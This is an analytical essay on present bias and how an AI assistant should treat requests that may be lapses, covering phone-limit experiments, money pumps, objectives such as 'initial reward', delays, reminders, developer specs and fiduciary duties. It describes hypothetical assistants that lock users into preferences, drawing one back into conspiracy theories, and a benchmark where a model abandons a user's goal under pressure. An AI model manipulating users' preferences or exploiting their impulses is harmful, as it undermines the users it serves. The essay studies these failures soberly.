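In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) directly estimate how much people's social media use exceeds what they would choose in advance. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on participants' phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Some participants, chosen at random, could set daily time limits for each app. A change to a limit took effect only the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

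Some gym members accepted contracts both for more visits and for fewer, which is a reason not to read too much into such choices. But they made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas the phone users had weeks to drop their limits. Those who used the limits more also tended to report more problems with their phone use.

Other participants, also chosen at random, received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. So using these apps seems to form a habit that leads people to use them more later.

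Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in a model and estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, or 31 percent, if they had no self-control problems. This figure is higher than 22 minutes because giving in today also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how habits fade, and on volunteers whom the researchers had guided through setting their limits early in the pandemic.

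Participants also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. A system that reads every minute as a preference would be nearly right about the first group and badly wrong about the second. People can also overuse something and still be glad to have it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and they cite estimates that single platforms are worth far more than that to their users as a whole.

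The experiment doesn't show how much of the 48 minutes comes from the way companies design their apps. People also overeat cashews, which nobody has designed to be hard to resist. But the habit matters for rules against changing people, because a hundred evenings of scrolling probably make the next evening's scrolling harder to resist, even if a hundred offers of chips may leave a woman's taste for them unchanged. A system that exploits an impulse by treating it as a lasting preference may therefore create that preference.

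Courts and governments have started to act on such concerns. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. According to Allcott and colleagues, this was the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial. New York passed a law in 2024 that prohibits platforms from showing algorithmically selected feeds to users under 18 without a parent's consent. The European Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the EU's Digital Services Act.

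All of these require a way to tell an addictive feature from one that people simply enjoy. Time spent on the app doesn't distinguish them, because it goes up in both cases. Allcott and colleagues propose asking what users would choose in advance. Under their proposal, a feature is engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time in future, and addictive if it makes them want to restrict themselves.

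### Whether competition or experience would protect her

If several sellers offered locks and keys, each would undercut the others until prices were close to the cost of turning a key. The woman would then lose almost nothing on the pair. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove more generally that consumers in competitive markets are safe from Dutch books even if their preferences are inconsistent and they are wrong about their own future behavior.

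This protects her money, because she pays less for the chips, but she still eats them. The proof also assumes that preferences are *time-separable*, meaning that the value of what she consumes on one day doesn't depend on what she consumed on other days. Habits violate this assumption, so the 2007 theorem doesn't cover social media if the phone experiment is right that its use is habit-forming. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives a different condition under which consumers with changing tastes can't trade themselves into poverty.

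Competition protects consumers in this theorem but not borrowers in Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, because those borrowers can't freely switch lenders once they have signed. If they could, a borrower in the three-period model would never repay more than she expected to. An assistant that has learned someone's habits over several years may be more like the loan than the lock, since that person would have to start again with any other assistant.

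In an earlier version of the theorem, Yariv and Laibson (*Safety in Markets*, 2004) find that when trading has costs, Dutch books are plausible only if people misjudge what they will do later. People should misjudge their later choices less as they gain experience. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, a study of payday borrowing, supports this. All but the least experienced quarter of borrowers predicted correctly, on average, whether they would borrow again. The 103 experts the researchers consulted had expected borrowers to be far too optimistic.

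But the borrowers in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* would also pay a considerable premium for an incentive not to borrow again. They knew they would borrow again and wished they wouldn't. Experience can cure naivety without reducing present bias. A woman who has learned that she always gives in will stop buying locks but will keep accepting chips at noon. Learning can also be slow. The control group in the phone experiment kept underestimating its future use by about 4 percent, even though the researchers reminded people of their recent use before each prediction.

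A forum post, *Does Hyperbolic Discounting Really Exist?*, raises a simpler doubt. If so many people are open to money pumps, it is odd that so few businesses seem to run them, since even the diet and gambling industries are fairly small. This is probably partly because a pump only works if the seller meets the same person in both moods and can tell the moods apart. A shopkeeper rarely can, but an assistant that places a person's orders every week has the date and time of every order. Such assistants are a reason to expect more of this exploitation in future, but not evidence that it is happening now.

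### Whether it is paternalistic to object

Objecting to the hundred offers requires ranking Monday's values above Friday's, which a defender of the assistant can fairly call paternalism. Earlier values are not always the better guide, as the women who changed their minds about anesthesia during labor show. But objecting to the lock and key doesn't require ranking one day's values above the other's, because they leave her worse off by the values of both days.

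Someone can also object to the offers without having to support taking the chips away. In the model of payday borrowing, a ban on the loans makes borrowers worse off, while limits on repeated borrowing might make them better off. In some versions of the phone experiment, people who had reached their limit could extend it after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. Anyone who wanted more time could have it, but they had to decide minutes ahead, when the next video was less tempting.

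Private institutions already restrict people for their own good on a large scale. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) points to employers, who provide compulsory health and retirement benefits and push their staff to work much as teachers push a class. He finds it puzzling that employers don't advertise these restrictions as a service. Customers may not want to hear that they need restrictions, and a company would then have trouble attracting them by advertising a more restrained assistant.

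The canteen could keep selling chips to everyone who asks but stop its assistant from offering them at noon. The woman who misses breakfast would then lose offers that were worth 40 units to her. To avoid that, the assistant could ask both women on a Monday whether they would like to be offered chips on Fridays when they are hungry. The woman who misses breakfast would say yes, while the woman with the present bias, who eats the same breakfast every week and gets 6 units of pleasure from chips whenever she has them, would say no.

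## Choosing what an assistant should do when it cannot tell

Suppose a woman has given an assistant a standing order for salad, and at noon on Friday she asks it for chips. She may be having a lapse, or she may have come to like chips more. The assistant often can't tell which, because nobody has asked her on a Monday what she wants for Friday. It may therefore serve a lapse or refuse a real change of mind.

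An assistant that treats every impulse as a new preference will keep helping people abandon plans they still want to follow. If a designer tries to prevent this by making the assistant ignore all later requests, it will keep holding people to their plans after they have really changed their minds.

### Holding her to what she first wanted

Carroll and colleagues call the objective behind such an assistant *initial reward*. It judges every step by the reward function the person had at the start:

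total = R₀(step 0) + R₀(step 1) + R₀(step 2) + …

Developers can arrive at this objective through the common method of training a model of what a user wants, then training a system to score well on that model. The objective looks safe because the system scores outcomes the same way even if the user's wants change, so it seems to have no incentive to change them. If Alice asked an assistant with this objective to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, it would refuse forever.

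The main problem is *lock-in*. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The system then scores best by showing him conspiracy theories at every step. If he loses interest, it scores best by drawing him back in, because his new wish to be left alone doesn't affect its score. Retraining the system on his current preferences may not help, since he will ask for more conspiracy theories as long as he is locked in. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first approves of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot keeps encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them without it.

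Optimizing for initial reward doesn't even guarantee that the assistant will leave people as they are. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. The assistant gets him writing, and he comes to hate living as a poet. It keeps encouraging him anyway, because the earlier Derek would have approved.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious objectives allows a course of action only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. At the canteen, doing nothing means sending the salad. Those reward functions always include the one she had when she placed the order, so the rule never allows a plain switch to chips, and she is no better off than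 under the initial reward objective. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose wishes count.

### How sure the assistant has to be

Let q be the probability that Friday's request is a lapse. If it is, ordering the chips leaves her 2 units worse off by Monday's values than refusing. If she has really changed, the chips are worth 0.4 to her, so refusing leaves her 0.4 worse off than ordering. The expected loss is therefore 2q from ordering and 0.4 × (1 − q) from refusing. Ordering is better only if q is below 1/6, so the assistant should be more than 83 percent sure that the request isn't a lapse before it orders the chips.

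In this calculation, a woman who has merely missed breakfast counts as a case of real change, because chips are worth 0.4 to her that day even by Monday's values. Her standing order, though, should stay as it was.

The assistant could also make her wait. Suppose a woman who really wants the chips loses 0.1 by eating late, and that a lapse passes during the wait. The average loss from waiting is 0.1 × (1 − q). This is less than the loss from refusing unless the assistant is certain of a lapse, when both losses are zero. It is less than the loss from serving once q exceeds 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05.

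| Probability of a lapse (q) | Loss from serving | Loss from refusing | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

This calculation assumes that the plan should prevail when the request is a lapse. The loss of 2 is measured by her preferences on Monday, which give Saturday's damage full weight. If her wishes on Friday should count instead, serving a lapse gains her 0.4, and the assistant should serve her at once whatever q is. So the calculation can't settle the dispute between the plan and the later choice, and is useful only to a helper who has already decided to favor the plan in a lapse.

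The threshold also depends on how much the change matters to her. The woman who came to count the damage as 4 instead of 8 loses 2 units when the assistant refuses her, so the threshold for serving rises from 1/6 to 1/2. Many people would also resent being overruled by a lunch app, which adds to the harm of refusing.

The case for waiting weakens quickly as more lapses outlast the wait. If half of them do and the assistant then serves the chips, waiting is the best of the three policies only when q is between about 0.09 and 0.23.

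### A wait that lets a lapse pass

Suppose she makes her request at noon and the assistant waits until twenty past to ask her again. She can again have the chips right away, so with a β of 0.7 they are again worth 0.4 to her. This kind of wait helps with cravings that fade, such as one set off by the smell of frying, but not with present bias, which is a steady preference for whatever is immediate.

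It works better to put the wait between the request and the chips, so that the pleasure and the damage are both in the future when she decides. Chips are then worth −1.4 to the present-biased woman, so she doesn't ask for them. A woman who has come to like chips more still asks, because they have a positive value for her however far off they are. Since only the second woman asks, the assistant doesn't have to work out which of the two it is dealing with.

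The next-day delay on changing a limit in the phone experiment worked this way. But the delay has to be longer than the period a person treats as "now", and for lunch nobody knows whether that is ten minutes or a whole morning. A long delay is also useless to a woman who missed breakfast today. A short wait makes sense for a single lunch, and a longer one for a change to the standing order, where a mistake loses her 2 units every week.

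People can game a waiting rule. She could ask for chips at nine every Friday to have them available, then decide at noon, when the wait is over and the chips are in front of her. If she is naive, she will see no harm in this because she expects to choose the salad. If she sometimes misses breakfast, she has a good reason to do it. Making the early request binding would close the loophole, but it would also take away the flexibility that the hungry woman needs. A canteen that earns more from chips could exploit the same loophole by prompting her to make the request at nine.

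### Asking away from the temptation

The assistant can also improve its estimate of q by asking her on a Monday what she wants on Friday. With the same noise in her choices as before, the present-biased woman picks chips on about 20 percent of Mondays, while a woman who now values chips at 0.4 picks them on about 60 percent. If the assistant starts with q at 1/2, one Monday order of chips lowers it to about 1/4, and a second lowers it to about 1/10, which is low enough to serve her chips. But that takes two weeks, and her answers, like the other signs of a genuine change, can mislead.

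Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested a way of asking that needs fewer questions. They had 898 people rate news articles by how much they actually wanted to read each one and by how much they would ideally want to. They used these answers to train a program to predict both ratings for a new person from that person's reactions to other articles, including whether they would read something now or save it for later.

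In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants each got one article recommendation, chosen by predicted actual ratings, by predicted ideal ratings, or at random. The important comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the first two methods would have picked different articles. The method based on ideal ratings was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the method based on actual ratings was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

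People chose to read the "ideal" article less often (40 percent against 52) and enjoyed it half a point less on a seven-point scale, but they felt 0.7 of a point better off for having read it. They would also have paid about 19 percent more per month for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again. A company that chose the version with more clicks would have dropped the one its customers valued more.

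Two features of the design make the ideal recommendations look better than they are. Everybody had to read the recommended article even if they hadn't chosen it, while on a real site most people would have skipped it and gained nothing. They also gave their ratings right after reading a single article, when it is easy to feel improved by tips on personal finance. A rating of what one would ideally read can also be too austere, just as Monday's order can, and participants did lose some enjoyment.

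### Limits she sets herself

Of these options, a limit that she chooses in advance and can override only after a delay has the best evidence, which comes from the phone experiment. But a rigid limit that suits an ordinary Friday also blocks the chips on a Friday when she has missed breakfast. Signing up for a limit also doesn't prove that she wants it, as the gym members' contracts showed.

Removing a temptation may also fail to get the person to do what they planned. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer who has several routes to finishing a project and counts future effort and rewards at half their value (β = 1/2). The thorough route includes a full evaluation and takes three stages of 10 units of effort each, which he perceives as 10 + (10 + 10)/2 = 20. He perceives a shortcut without the evaluation as 10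 + (2 + 10)/2 = 16. The reward for finishing is 36, which feels like 18 to him. That is more than the perceived effort of the shortcut but less than that of the thorough route, so he takes the shortcut.

If his manager blocks the shortcut, he still doesn't do the evaluation. He turns to another route with partial testing, which he perceives as 10 + (8 + 8)/2 = 18. Adding an easy link from that route back to the thorough one does work. After the first stage, he perceives the link and the remaining work as 1 + (10 + 10)/2 = 11, and he completes all of it. The canteen equivalent would be to put a better salad next to the chips instead of hiding the chips. Belova and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of changes that works is computationally hard in general, even for some simple arrangements of tasks.

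### Reminding her of the goal

The gentlest safeguard is to remind her that she ordered salad on Monday. This leaves the choice with her and inconveniences her very little if her preferences have really changed. It should help if she hasn't thought ahead to Saturday. But if she has plain present bias, she already knows what chips will do to her, so she learns nothing from the reminder. It also becomes nagging if repeated every Friday. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that heavy-handed guidance can provoke *reactance*, the urge to resist being steered, and that people then use the system less.

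A reminder also depends on the assistant holding on to the goal when she argues against it. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called GoalPref-Bench. Each of its 250 scenarios sets a long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, against an immediate preference that gets in its way, such as a taste for extreme workouts. In the longest test, one copy of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight language model from 2025, defended the goal for ten rounds while another copy played the user and argued for the preference.

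The odds that the defender sided with the preference rose by about 40 percent with each round. Giving the defender a profile of the user made no clear difference. When the user argued from personal experience, the odds were about 4.6 times as high as with impersonal arguments. This is discouraging for any safeguard that works by conversation, because people in the middle of a lapse tend to have personal reasons ready. A delay in the ordering system has the advantage of working the same way whatever the user argues.

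However, the benchmark measures only one of the two mistakes, giving way too easily. Each scenario stipulates that the user really wants the goal, so a model that never gave way would get a perfect score, even though it would also refuse someone who had truly changed their mind and came back ten times with good reasons. The users were also simulated, and other models may hold out better.

Giving a model more information about a person does not always make it more likely to go along with them. In a separate test, Kelley and Riedl gave nine models 250 requests for personal advice, with and without a user profile. A judging program compared the replies in pairs and found the one written with the profile more accepting of the user's view of the problem only 27 percent of the time. With a profile, the models more often used the information in it to question that view.

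### Doing what she asks

An assistant that simply complies never refuses a real change of mind, and for most requests complying is clearly right. When someone asks for a taxi or a synonym, the chance that the request is a lapse is far below 5 percent, and even a short wait would do more harm than good.

When lapses are common, an assistant that simply complies leaves her to resist temptation on her own. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but their well-being did not improve. If a recommender learns from what she opens, she also has to train it by skipping tempting items, and Shirali calculates how far ahead she must plan for that to be worthwhile. Suppose a rewarding item is worth 5 to her and a tempting one 4, and other users' habits push the algorithm strongly toward the tempting one. Skipping it is worthwhile only if she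 plans more than 5/(5 − 4) = 5 steps ahead. If the tempting item is worth 4.5, she has to plan more than 10 steps ahead, so temptations are harder to train away when they are nearly as good as the rewarding item.

A button that means "not this" lowers the number of steps required. If the tempting item would hold her for ten minutes and the other for four, and pressing the button counts as a loss of 0.1 units, the 5 steps fall to 5 − (4 × 4/10 − 0.1) = 3.5. These figures are only illustrative, because they come from a mathematical model in which she knows what each item is worth to her and the algorithm correctly predicts how she will respond. The button is an easy improvement on plain compliance, but she has to press it when she is tempted.

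### What developers' rules say

In *Claude's Constitution*, the rules Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to consider what a user wants right now, the goals behind the request and any unstated standards, and to respect her right to decide about her own life. They also ask Claude to care about her well-being by giving "appropriate weight" to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or dishonest.

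This list includes both sides of the problem but doesn't say how to weigh them. The closest thing to an answer is an example in which a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude may voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. Applied to lunch, that would mean reminding the person of Monday's order and then ordering the chips. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to fixed rules, but they grant that rules make a model harder to manipulate, which matters if a user can change its answer by pressing it for ten rounds.

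OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* commits its models to benefiting users, not to increasing revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them. That rules out pursuing acceptances for their own sake, but it doesn't help an assistant that mistakes a lapse for a benefit. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also lets users or developers override some defaults. This works well for a person whose preferences have changed, but if she is having a lapse, a default she can lift at noon on Friday protects her no better than Monday's order did. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the August 2026 changes to the Model Spec, which mainly concern teenagers, false premises and clarity about what a model can do.

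Anderson and colleagues want companies to go further and offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with her, or a coach that challenges her. A coach would have to justify its objections, and she could always overrule it. Developers would judge the mode by later results such as regret and progress toward her goals, though Anderson and colleagues concede that these results arrive late and are hard to train on.

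Letting her choose the assistant's role, for instance by picking the coach on Monday, avoids much of the paternalism. But if she can switch to the concierge at noon on Friday with immediate effect, the coach can do little more than remind her of her plan. If the switch takes effect the next day, the coach becomes a real commitment, and it will sometimes hold her to a plan she has good reason to drop.

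### Regulating influence, and duties of loyalty

Other proposals concern the whole relationship between a person and a system. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will shape what people want whatever their designers intend. A system should therefore improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence:* it keeps down the conflict between her short-term wants, her goals and her values.
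- *Reflective endorsement:* looking back at the end of a period, she approves of how it went.
- *Bounded influence:* it doesn't shift her preferences too far or too fast, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention.
- *Epistemic integrity:* it doesn't add to the factual errors behind her preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty:* the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open.

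The last constraint supports waiting, which keeps both lunches available while the assistant finds out more. But keeping options open also means leaving the chips on the counter, and a woman who finds them hard to resist can be worse off with more options. Inner coherence has a similar weakness, because a system can reduce the conflict between her plan and her craving either by strengthening the plan or by soothing her until she stops caring about her health. Reflective endorsement depends on when the period ends, because she approves of the chips on Friday and regrets them on Saturday.

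Kanwal and Tran object that the cautious rule proposed by Carroll and colleagues would often recommend doing nothing. They acknowledge that their own constraints don't determine what a system should do until someone decides which changes in a person count as improvements. They also admit that comparing a person with how she would have developed without intervention fails in cases like addiction, where leaving her alone is part of the harm.

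*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) draws on fiduciary law. A *fiduciary*, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward the person who relies on them. These duties exist because the client is vulnerable and no contract can list everything the expert should do. Much the same is true of users and AI systems. Most people don't read the terms they accept, and a program trained to get clicks can learn to present an interface that gets people to consent without understanding what they're agreeing to.

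Under their procedure, a designer identifies whom the system serves and in what setting, works out those people's best interests, and then makes the system loyal to those interests and careful in serving them. Loyalty would rule out selling her a way to bind herself to a plan on Monday and a way out of it on Friday. It helps much less when an assistant is honest and has nothing to gain from either lunch, because the difficulty then is knowing her best interests. Trust law sometimes answers such questions with an expert standard, as when it requires trustees to invest as modern portfolio theory recommends. The equivalent for lunch would be a dietitian's standard, but a woman who had thought it over and decided to enjoy her food could reasonably object to it.

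The narrower duty of impartiality may fit her case better. Trustees whose beneficiaries have conflicting interests don't have to treat them all equally, but they may not let favoritism or their own advantage influence their decisions. If we think of the woman on Monday and the woman on Friday as two beneficiaries, the assistant could side with either, provided that the canteen's profit on chips played no part in its choice.

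Benthall and Shekman describe the law on applying fiduciary duties to AI as unsettled and take no position on which systems should have them. These duties let a court review an agent's conduct afterward, and a judge could review how the assistant handled this lunch without deciding what the woman truly wanted. It might be enough to ask whether the assistant was careful, given what it knew at noon on Friday, and whether it could easily have asked her on Monday.
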